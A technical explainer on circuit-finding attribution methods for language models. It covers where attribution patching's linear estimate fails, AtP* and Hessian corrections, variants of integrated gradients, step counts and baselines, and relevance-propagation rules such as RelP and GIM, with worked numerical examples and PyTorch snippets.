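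The scores were much less accurate than this result suggests. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so real effects were about half as large as predicted. The errors were worst for edges that start at the embedding, where the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off. The estimates only had to separate important edges from the rest, which is easier than estimating the size of each effect accurately. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept gave better circuits than attribution patching alone.

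This ranking doesn't always work. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, reports that edge attribution patching didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits in early tests. The study used real patches instead and tested only attention heads to limit computation.

### Where the linear estimate fails

The most serious errors come from flat regions. If every other score in an attention head stays fixed, the weight on one token is a sigmoid function of that token's score, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a patch moves the input of the sigmoid from 8 to 0. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, a change of −0.50. The slope at 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient estimate is −8 × 0.000335 = −0.0027, about 190 times too small. A researcher who sorts by score would probably overlook this component.

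In the opposite direction, the slope at 0 is 0.25 and the gradient predicts a rise of 2.0, four times the true 0.50. This error is less harmful because a real patch will expose it. The slope at 4, the midpoint, predicts −0.14 for the original move, still far from the true −0.50. For small changes in the state the model reads its answer from, *Whose Effect Is It* (2026) derives that the error from the starting-point gradient is about twice the midpoint error and has the opposite sign when a set contains each prompt pair in both orders. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many points along the way.

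Normalization causes a different error when the patch replaces the whole residual stream. For example, the stream might be a vector of two numbers, which normalization divides by its length. If the corrupted stream is (1, 0) and the clean one is (0, 1), the patch changes the normalized stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Stretching a vector doesn't change its direction, so at (1, 0) the gradient with respect to the first number is zero. The estimate therefore adds the new component without removing the old one, giving (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). This is why Nanda found poor estimates even near the final layer, where little computation remains and the estimates should have been nearly exact. Nanda suggests holding the length constant in the backward pass, which gives the right answer here. In a similar toy model, Kramár and colleagues found that this generally helps when the two vectors are more than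 60 degrees apart and often hurts when they are closer.

Attribution patching can overestimate an effect when it passes through a product of two activations that depend on the same input. For example, an attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the residual stream. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate this with x = 3, a query 4x = 12 and a key 5x = 15. Setting x to zero reduces the product from 180 to 0. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so the estimated change is 3 × 120 = 360. This is twice the true change because the gradient counts x through both the query and the key.

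These errors can make the scores useless for some components. *RelP* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between attribution patching and real patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the two-names task. The RelP method uses the same number of passes with different rules for the backward pass, and its correlation with real patching was 0.956.

### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* in 2024 to find the components that attribution patching wrongly scores near zero. They define a component's importance as the average absolute effect of replacing its value in the clean run with its value from the other prompt, so they compute the gradient on the clean run. AtP* has separate fixes for the two causes they identified for these misses, saturation and cancellation.

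Saturation is the flat-region problem, which mostly affects queries and keys. The QK fix recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For queries, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the other prompt and save the queries.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the keys and the attention weights.
3. Compute the attention weights that the saved queries would produce with the clean keys.
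4. Subtract the clean weights, and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights.

In the sigmoid example, step 3 gives the true change in weight, −0.50, instead of −0.0027. The estimate is still linear from the attention weights onward.

Keys are harder, because every later position uses each key, and the fix has to test one changed key at a time. If it recomputed the whole softmax for each key, the computation would grow with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one score in a softmax leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the patch lowers the first score by 1.79, the first weight falls to 0.2. The other two share the remaining 0.8 in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.2. The computation then grows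 only with the square of the prompt length. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less computation than two forward passes.

Cancellation happens when a component affects the metric both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly offset each other. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the effect through one later layer is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

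GradDrop breaks such cancellations by blocking one layer at a time:

1. Run the forward pass on the clean prompt once and keep its graph.
2. For each layer, run a backward pass in which the gradient at that layer's contribution to the residual stream is zero. This removes every path through the layer.
3. Compute all the attribution scores from each of these backward passes.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of its scores and divide by L − 1, where L is the number of layers. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

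In a 24-layer model, blocking the layer responsible for the −0.99 gives a score of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.01. The scores sum to 1.22, and dividing by 23 gives 0.053. This is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate, which may be enough for the component to be selected for actual patching. In PyTorch, tensor hooks that return zeros can block a layer, and every backward pass except the last needs `retain_graph=True`.

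Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts included single pairs about names and about cities, a pair of unrelated texts, and sets of 100 to 120 pairs. They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the real patches that checked them. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, and it was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated texts. For queries and keys, most of the improvement came from the QK fix. The best method depended on the setting:

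| Method | Extra cost per prompt pair | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | none | neurons, over many prompt pairs |
| With the QK fix | less than 2 forward passes | attention components, over many prompt pairs |
| AtP* (QK fix and GradDrop) | the QK fix plus L backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if they share intermediate results | a single prompt pair |

GradDrop helps less over many pairs because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, and averaging over pairs already hides it. The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is mixed. Of the three most significant neurons that GradDrop recovered, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

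Kramár and colleagues compared rankings rather than the sizes of the estimates, so their results don't show how accurate an individual AtP* score is. They also provide a statistical test that bounds the effect of any component AtP* missed.

### Correcting the estimates

Later work has focused on the size of the errors. Zhang and Wang start from the largest term that the Taylor expansion drops, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the difference between the two activations and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The full matrix would be far too large, but the formula needs only its product with δ. PyTorch can compute this product by keeping the graph of the gradient (`create_graph=True`), taking the dot product of the gradient with δ, and differentiating again.

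A multi-step version splits the patch into several smaller moves and applies the correction at each one. The table gives the error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
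| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

In Pythia-410M the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall even five steps barely help. The method also corrects little of the error from saturation, because a flat region has tiny curvature as well as a tiny gradient. In the sigmoid example, the one-step correction changes the prediction from −0.0027 to −0.013, but the true change is −0.50. The QK fix handles saturation in attention because it recomputes the softmax.

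Zhang and Wang also found that corrections using only a neuron's own activation function gave worse estimates than no correction. This doesn't contradict Kramár and colleagues' results with the QK fix, because that fix applies to queries and keys, which feed straight into a softmax.

The Hessian correction needs an extra backward pass for each component, while a real patch of that component takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. Zhang and colleagues therefore use real patches for their corrections. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so their method patches a small sample of components, chosen to cover both high and low scores, and adds the median error to the score of every component it hasn't patched. It then uses the remaining compute to patch the highest-scoring components.

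With 256 real patches per layer, this correction reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B's neurons by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time checking only the highest scores. On Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14% to 18%, although the patches covered only 1% of the neurons. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the highest-scoring components instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on one set of prompts and applied to another are riskier. They reduced the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the two-names task.

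Matching activation patching more closely doesn't help when activation patching itself misses an effect. Edin and colleagues describe a head with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves all the weight to the other token, so the output stays at 1. The gradient for each score and the effect of each single patch are both zero, so the two methods agree. But removing the first two scores together moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

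## How are integrated gradients computed inside a model?

Integrated gradients uses the average slope between the two ends of a patch, whereas attribution patching uses the slope at only one end. Averaging keeps a flat stretch at the starting point from hiding an effect. In the sigmoid example, the average slope between 8 and 0 is 0.0625, and multiplying it by −8 gives the true change of −0.50.

### The original definition

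Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the method for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the embeddings of a text. The researcher picks a baseline x′, for example a black image, and moves from it to the real input x in a straight line. The score of the i-th input number is its total change times the average gradient along the line:

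```
IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i at x' + α(x − x') dα
     ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/n) · Σ ∂F/∂x_i at x' + (k/n)(x − x'),   k = 1 … n
```

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The second line replaces the integral with an average over n evenly spaced points. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which follows from the chain rule. As α grows, F changes at a rate equal to the sum of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i over all inputs. Integrating that rate gives the total change in F, and the integral of each term is one score. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of integrating with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat after x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. On the path from 0 to 2 the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so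 integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each single out the method within a class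 of attribution methods.

Input scores give the researcher no new information about the Mary and John pair. With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, 13 of the 14 token embeddings are the same in both prompts, so their scores are zero. By completeness, the one changed name gets the entire change in the logit difference, which the researcher already knew. To learn how the model uses that name, the researcher has to look at the activations between the embeddings and the logits.

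### Three quantities under one name

The 2017 definition doesn't cover internal activations, and later researchers extended it in different ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare three versions. Below, x is the clean input, x′ the corrupted one, y and y′ are an activation's values in the two runs, and M is the metric:

```
conductance     Σ  ∂M/∂y at x_k · (y at x_k − y at x_(k−1))
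IG-inputs       (y − y') · (1/n) · Σ  ∂M/∂y at x_k
IG-activations  (y − y') · (1/n) · Σ  ∂M/∂y at x, with y set to y_k

x_k = x' + (k/n)(x − x')    y_k = y' + (k/n)(y − y')    k = 1 … n
```

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced conductance, which measures how much of the input's attribution flows through y. Their definition multiplies the gradient of M with respect to y by the gradient of y with respect to each input, and sums over the inputs. Their implementation scaled poorly, so they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that the sum over inputs reduces to the rate at which y changes along the path. At each step, the program only has to multiply the gradient of M with respect to y by the change in y since the previous step.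 The formula has no 1/n because each change already covers only one step.

IG-inputs comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, who used it to score edges. It follows the same path through the inputs, but it averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change in y. IG-activations comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It leaves the input at its clean value and moves y directly, as if y were an input. (Both papers write the difference the other way round, corrupted minus clean, to estimate the effect of corrupting the activation.)

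A model with one hidden number shows how the three differ. Let the hidden number be y = x², where x is the input, and let M = y². As x goes from 0 to 1, y also goes from 0 to 1, and patching y changes M by exactly 1. The gradient of M with respect to y is 2y.

- For conductance, y changes at rate 2x, so the score is the integral of 2x² · 2x = 4x³ from 0 to 1, which is 1.
- For IG-activations, the score is the integral of 2y from 0 to 1, which is also 1.
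- For IG-inputs, the average of 2x² along the path is 2/3, and the total change in y is 1, so the score is 2/3.
- A single gradient gives 2 at the clean end and 0 at the corrupted end.

IG-inputs is too low because averaging over x gives too much weight to the early part of the path, where y moves slowly and the gradient is small. Near the end, y moves quickly and the gradient is large. Arora and colleagues regard conductance as the most principled of the three methods, and IG-inputs as a reasonable approximation to it when y changes at a fairly constant rate.

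Conductance doesn't always match activation patching either. Let y = x(1 − x) and M = x·y, again with x from 0 to 1. Patching y has no effect because y is 0 in both runs, and IG-activations and IG-inputs both give 0. Conductance gives −1/6 because y rises and then falls while its weight in M grows. Conductance divides the change in M along the whole path among the activations, whereas patching tests one activation in one run.

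Arora and colleagues include the factor 1/n in their main text but leave it out of the formulas for IG-inputs and IG-activations in their appendix. Marks and colleagues also print their sum without it. Code that follows these formulas literally returns scores n times too large. The ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold would keep far too many components.

### One unit or a whole layer

When IG-activations moves a single activation and nothing else, its score exactly equals the result of activation patching, because the integral of a slope is the change in the function. One forward pass gives the same number, so IG-activations only saves time when one set of steps scores many activations.

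Interpolating all of a layer's activations together can give different scores from changing them one at a time. Suppose M = y₁·y₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone to 0 in the clean run lowers M by 1, so the two effects add up to 2, although M itself changes by only 1. If both move together, each has an average gradient of 1/2 and scores 1/2, so the scores add up to the effect of replacing the entire layer. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses joint interpolation for this purpose. It moves all features of one layer from zero to their actual values and attributes each feature of the next layer to them.

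The scores add up to the full difference in output between the clean and corrupted runs only if the layer carries all the information. The residual stream after a given layer does, but it also passes around the MLP block, so the scores for one layer's MLP outputs add up to the effect of patching that block alone. The same condition applies to conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues prove is complete for any single hidden layer.

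Activations in different layers can't be interpolated in the same pass. If a hook overwrites a layer 5 output with a stored intermediate value, that value no longer depends on layer 3, so the gradient at layer 3 misses every path through that output. Marks and colleagues therefore interpolate one group of parallel activations at a time: the embeddings, then each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. GPT-2 small has 37 such groups, so ten steps per group take 370 forward and 370 backward passes, though each pass only needs to rerun the part of the model after the interpolated group. IG-inputs with ten steps takes ten forward and ten backward passes, regardless of the model's depth.

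Hanna and colleagues found that AutoCircuit, an existing circuit-finding library, took a shortcut by blending every component's current output with its corrupted output in the same pass. In a model that copies a number through two layers, where the number goes from 0 to 1, blending the second copy scales the gradient that reaches the first by α, so the first copy scores 1/2 instead of 1. In their tests on GPT-2 small, IG-inputs found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour better than this shortcut did on five of six tasks. IG-inputs did about as well as the slower layer-by-layer method.

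### From formula to code

A model can't process a token halfway between "John" and "Mary", so IG-inputs blends the embedding vectors. One program can compute both IG-inputs and conductance:

1. Run both prompts and save the embeddings and the activations to be scored.
2. For each k, set the embeddings to x_k, run the model, and run a backward pass from the metric.
3. Add the gradient at each activation to a running total. For conductance, multiply it first by the change in the activation since the previous step.
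4. For IG-inputs, divide the total by n and multiply by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

IG-activations requires replacing one layer's output inside the model. In the code below, `run_with` stands for a function that runs n copies of the clean prompt with the tensor `a` in place of that output and returns the n metrics.

```
def ig_layer(run_with, clean, corr, n):
    clean, corr = clean.detach(), corr.detach()   # [1, 14, 768]
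    alpha = (torch.arange(n) + 0.5) / n           # midpoints
    alpha = alpha.view(n, 1, 1)
    a = corr + alpha * (clean - corr)             # [n, 14, 768]
    a.requires_grad_(True)
    metrics = run_with(a)                         # [n]
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(metrics.sum(), a)
    return (clean - corr) * g.mean(0)
```

Summing the metrics gives each copy its own gradient, as in the batching trick for many targets. Using `metrics.mean()` instead would divide by n twice and make every score n times too small. Detaching the saved activations makes `a` a leaf, so the backward pass stops there.

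Running all n interpolation steps in one batch is fast, but it takes n times as much memory for saved tensors as running one step. A loop keeps only one step's graph in memory at a time and adds each gradient to a running total. Both methods give the same result up to rounding, as does splitting the steps into smaller batches.

### Where along the path to measure

The formulas above use the right rule, which includes the clean end of the path and leaves out the corrupted end. The left rule does the opposite, and the midpoint rule takes the middle of each step. With only a few steps, the choice matters a great deal. These are the scores for the model with y = x² and M = y², using five steps:

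| Quantity | Left | Midpoint | Right | Exact integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1 |
| IG-activations | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

With the right-endpoint rule, more steps make IG-inputs a worse estimate of the patching effect, because it converges to 2/3 instead of the true value of 1. For the sigmoid patch from 8 to 0, where the true change is −0.4997, five steps give −0.30 if they include the start point, −0.70 if they include the end point, and −0.4996 if they use midpoints. The midpoint rule takes the same amount of compute as the other two and is usually a better default for a smooth function.

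Published code and formulas use different rules. Hanna and colleagues use the right-endpoint rule, under which a single step is ordinary attribution patching from the clean run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the same method with the left-endpoint rule. Arora and colleagues note that a widely used benchmark's implementation takes its single step at the corrupted input, which would turn a score of 2 into 0 in the example. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for IG-activations that sums eleven gradients and divides by ten, which would overstate every effect in a linear model by 10%.

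Averaging the gradients at the two ends takes even less compute. It gives exactly 1 in the example, where the gradient changes linearly, but −1.00 for the sigmoid patch, twice the true change. It worked well in circuit finding, where Hanna and colleagues' five-step method beat it on only one of six tasks.

### How many steps are enough?

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, F(x) − F(x′), and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise comparing the sum with this total and adding steps if the two differ. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between them equals the numerical integration error in the total. The gap doesn't bound the error of any single score, since errors in different scores can cancel.

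When the gradient changes smoothly, the error shrinks predictably as the number of steps grows. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that, on synthetic data, the error roughly halved whenever the number of steps doubled, as theory predicts for the left and right rules. Image models often need few steps. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) found little improvement beyond about 32 steps on one image classifier. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports an error below 1% of the output change even at the smallest step counts it tested, and stable rankings at 64 steps for the vast majority of images.

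Language models can be much harder. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before the chatbot era, on text classification. They reported the detailed results for the large version of BERT on 100 news articles:

- For more than 60 articles, the error in the total fell below 5% within 100 steps.
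- For 98 articles, it did so at some point within 1,000 steps.
- A few articles still had errors above 700% with 5,000 steps.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because Makino and colleagues recorded the first number of steps at which the error fell below 5%, and the error could rise again with more steps. For one article, the error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870. The gradient was close to zero along most of the path but had a narrow spike, which a coarse grid can hit or miss by luck. The huge percentages may partly reflect the error measure, which divides by F(x) − F(x′) and so grows without limit as the two outputs get closer. Makino and colleagues recommend choosing the number of steps separately for each text by doubling it until the error settles.

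Later studies confirm that the number of steps varies. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) needed about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and chose 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. An alternative is to place more points where the output changes quickly, as *Integrated Decision Gradients* does. Singhi and Swain (2024) report in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that choosing the points well reduces computation by up to a factor of four.

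Circuit researchers use far fewer steps. Marks et al. and Arora et al. use ten, and Hanna et al. use five. Hanna et al. tested up to 50 steps and found that any number above two gave similarly good circuits on three tasks. They suggest that the path is shorter, because a clean and a corrupted prompt are probably closer together than an image and a black square, and that finding a circuit may not require an accurate integral. Their data support the second reason. When they compared both methods with real patches, IG-inputs had only slightly smaller errors than edge attribution patching and ranked the edges worse, yet its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well. Five steps may therefore be enough to choose candidates, but they don't guarantee accurate effect sizes.

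### Noise that more steps don't remove

Some of the noise would remain even if the integral were computed exactly. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives an example image where the output barely changes over the last 70% of the path, but the gradients remain large. Positive and negative terms cancel in the total, so completeness holds, but individual pixels can still accumulate large scores from this part of the path.

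The evidence for internal activations is less direct. Marks and colleagues report that IG-activations was clearly more accurate than attribution patching for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream of Pythia-70M, where attribution patching underestimates effects. Attribution patching was already accurate for other components. Arora and colleagues cite the noise of integrated gradients on deep models as a reason to replace it with RelP, which needs one backward pass. They found smaller circuits with RelP in Llama 3.1 8B, but they ran integrated gradients with ten steps, so the difference could come from a flaw in the method or from a poor approximation of the integral.

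### The baseline decides the question

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the reference value, or baseline, among the five basic mathematical choices behind an attribution method. In the model M = y² with y = 1, y scores 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.75 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of −1. All three scores are correct because each is the change in M from a different starting point.

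For text classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. No real token has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is a natural limit. They also want the model's output for the baseline to be near zero. They warn that this isn't sufficient, because an image altered to fool the model can also produce a near-zero output, and those alterations would affect the scores. Makino and colleagues chose the baseline for which the model's predictions were most evenly spread.

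Inside a model, the main choices of baseline are the activation from a corrupted prompt and zero. Marks et al. and Arora et al. use zero for ordinary text, which has no matching second prompt. For a feature that is usually inactive, zero means that the feature is off. For an attention head's output, zero may lie far outside the normal range, and the path then runs through states the model never reaches on real text. Hanna et al. cite earlier work that, for this reason, advises against setting activations to zero.

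### An impossibility theorem

The strongest theoretical objection concerns completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

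By the theorem, no test based only on a complete and linear score is guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions about small changes, such as whether the output rises when a feature increases a little. For example, with a single feature, the score is f(x) − f(x′). Let x = 1 and x′ = 0. The function f(t) = t has a score of 1 and is rising at t = 1. A function that equals 3t until t = 0.5 and 2 − t after that has the same score, but it is falling at t = 1. The score depends on what the function does far from x, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score there is a model that has both. They assume that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x being tested and that the class of models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are.

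A worst-case theorem could still leave the methods useful on average, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the attribution scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature locally at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random. They also prove that the plain gradient always gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change. They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly with changed inputs.

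This result doesn't undermine the usual purpose of attribution inside a model, because for a single activation, f(x) − f(x′) is exactly the effect that activation patching measures. But the theorem does mean that a high score doesn't guarantee that strengthening the activation slightly will raise the metric, which matters, for example, when a researcher wants to steer the model. The theorem doesn't cover attribution patching or IG-inputs, since neither is complete, but that isn't a reason to prefer them.

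Researchers have responded by changing what attribution produces. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features together. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead train an ordering of the components. At each training step, their method draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components, replaces the rest with values from the corrupted prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's behaviour. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply because an ordering doesn't have to add up to a total, and that optimizing the task directly is what Bilodeau and colleagues asked for. They also prove that one step of plain gradient descent from equal scores gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. The two methods differ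 because Matryoshka Attribution continues training, which can take thousands of steps for each task.

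## When should the backward pass be changed on purpose?

Integrated gradients needs many backward passes. Another group of methods runs only one but changes what it computes, leaving the forward pass the same. These methods apply a stop-gradient at chosen operations, a deliberate detach that makes the backward pass treat a quantity as constant. GradDrop also alters the backward pass, but it blocks whole layers in turn rather than changing individual operations.

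Changing the gradient makes sense when a researcher wants to rank many components by their contribution to an output and can test the top-ranked ones afterwards. If the researcher instead wants to know what a tiny change in an activation would do, the ordinary gradient already gives that exactly, so changing it doesn't make sense.

The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that began in 2015. LRP passes a model's output backwards and divides it among the inputs of each operation, keeping the total the same from layer to layer. *RelP* (relevance patching) applies these rules to attribution patching, replacing only the gradient.

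### Gradients that add up to the wrong total

With a baseline of zero, an activation's score is its value times its gradient. For a linear function, these scores add up to the output. For some other functions, they add up to a fixed multiple of it. Suppose that multiplying every input by c multiplies the output by c^k. Differentiating f(cx) = c^k · f(x) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

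```
Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = k · f(x)
```

Gradient times input gives the correct total for a linear function, which has k = 1, but twice the output for a product of two linear functions, which has k = 2. For example, (2x)(3x) = 6x² has output 6 and gradient 12 at x = 1, so gradient times input gives 12, because the gradient counts x once through each factor. The half rule corrects this by halving the gradient that passes back through the product, which gives 6.

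In every MLP block of a Llama model, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, applies an activation function to one of them (the gate), and multiplies the result by the other. Arora and colleagues point out that without the half rule, a path's score would double at every gated MLP block it passes through.

Normalization has k = 0, because scaling its input doesn't change its output. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the metric is the first of these numbers, its gradient with respect to the two inputs is (0.128, −0.096). Gradient times input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0 although the metric is 0.6. Treating the length as the constant 5 changes the gradient to (0.2, 0), and the scores then add up to 0.6.

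Activation functions have no fixed k. Llama uses SiLU, which multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z). At z = −2 the output is −0.238 but the slope is −0.091, so slope times input gives +0.182, which has the wrong sign. RelP treats sigmoid(z) as a constant, here 0.119, so its score is 0.119 × −2 = −0.238, equal to the output. This constant is the output divided by the input, which is also the average slope between 0 and z. For a single activation function, RelP therefore gives the same score as integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

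In an attention head, both the attention weights and the values depend on the residual stream. RelP holds the weights constant, so the head's output becomes a linear function of the values.

With all four rules in place, the backward pass treats the model as linear. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores are then complete without numerical integration. Llama has no bias terms (constants added inside a layer), so the scores of its token embeddings add up to the metric itself.

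The proof assumes a baseline of zero, but a corrupted prompt doesn't give a zero baseline. If x goes from 1 to 2 in the product above, the output rises from 6 to 24, a change of 18. The ordinary gradient at x = 2 predicts a change of 24 and the halved gradient predicts 12, so both are off by 6. For smaller changes in x, the ordinary gradient is more accurate, and as the change shrinks towards zero, the half rule's estimate approaches half the true effect.

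### The rules as code

Each rule takes a line or two in PyTorch. `detach()` returns a tensor with the same values but no history.

```
# Normalization: constant denominator
scale = torch.sqrt(x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps)
x_norm = x / scale.detach()

# Activation function (SiLU): constant factor
gate = z * torch.sigmoid(z).detach()

# Gate times the other weighted sum: half the gradient
p = gate * up
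neurons = 0.5 * p + 0.5 * p.detach()

# Attention: constant weights
head_out = weights.detach() @ values
```

These lines replace the corresponding ones in the model's code. PyTorch's built-in attention function doesn't return the weights, but detaching the queries and keys before calling it has the same effect, because the weights depend on nothing else in the model.

None of these changes may alter the model's output. The constants should be the values that the original model computes on this prompt, and an altered forward pass gives different values. For example, a programmer who writes `0.5 * p` and forgets the second term halves every neuron's activation. The program still runs and returns plausible scores, but they are scores for the altered model. A programmer can catch such errors by running the original and modified models on the same prompts and comparing the logits, which should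 agree up to rounding.

An unmodified model also produces identical logits, so they don't show that the rules are active. A second test for Llama with a zero baseline is that the embedding scores should sum to the metric.

### What each method holds constant

RelP is one of several combinations of these rules. They differ mostly in their treatment of attention.

| Method | Normalization denominator | Activation function | Attention weights | Products |
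|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | constant | constant factor | constant | halved in the MLP |
| AttnLRP | constant | constant factor | ordinary softmax gradient | halved in the MLP, at query times key, and at weight times value |
| GIM | constant | ordinary gradient | softmax gradient at a higher temperature | halved at the same three places |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | constant | constant factor | ordinary softmax gradient | adjustable shares |
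| Anthropic's circuit tracing | constant | transcoders replace the MLP blocks | constant | no MLP product |

AttnLRP, from 2024, lets the gradient reach the queries and keys. Completeness then no longer holds exactly, because a softmax has nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study benchmark mistakes. They could identify a clean pair of tokens, one wrong and one right, for only 17% of the failures on GAIA2 and 41% on a mathematics benchmark, and they found the scores informative in some but not all of these cases.

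GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) comes from Edin and colleagues and addresses the kind of head described earlier, which splits its attention between two interchangeable tokens. They derive the gradient of the metric M with respect to one attention score s_j:

```
∂M/∂s_j = w_j · Σ w_k · (g_j − g_k)
```

Here w_k is the attention weight on token k, and g_k is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. If two tokens have the same g, their terms cancel. Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the gradients g are 1, 1 and 0. The gradient with respect to the first attention score is then 0.495 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005, although the first two tokens supply the whole output.

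GIM computes this gradient as if the softmax had a temperature of 2, dividing every score by 2 first. At that temperature, the weights are 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the gradient rises to about 0.015. The forward pass still uses the original weights. In code, the weights are replaced with `w2 + (w - w2).detach()`, where `w2` holds the weights at temperature 2. Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in every input they tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

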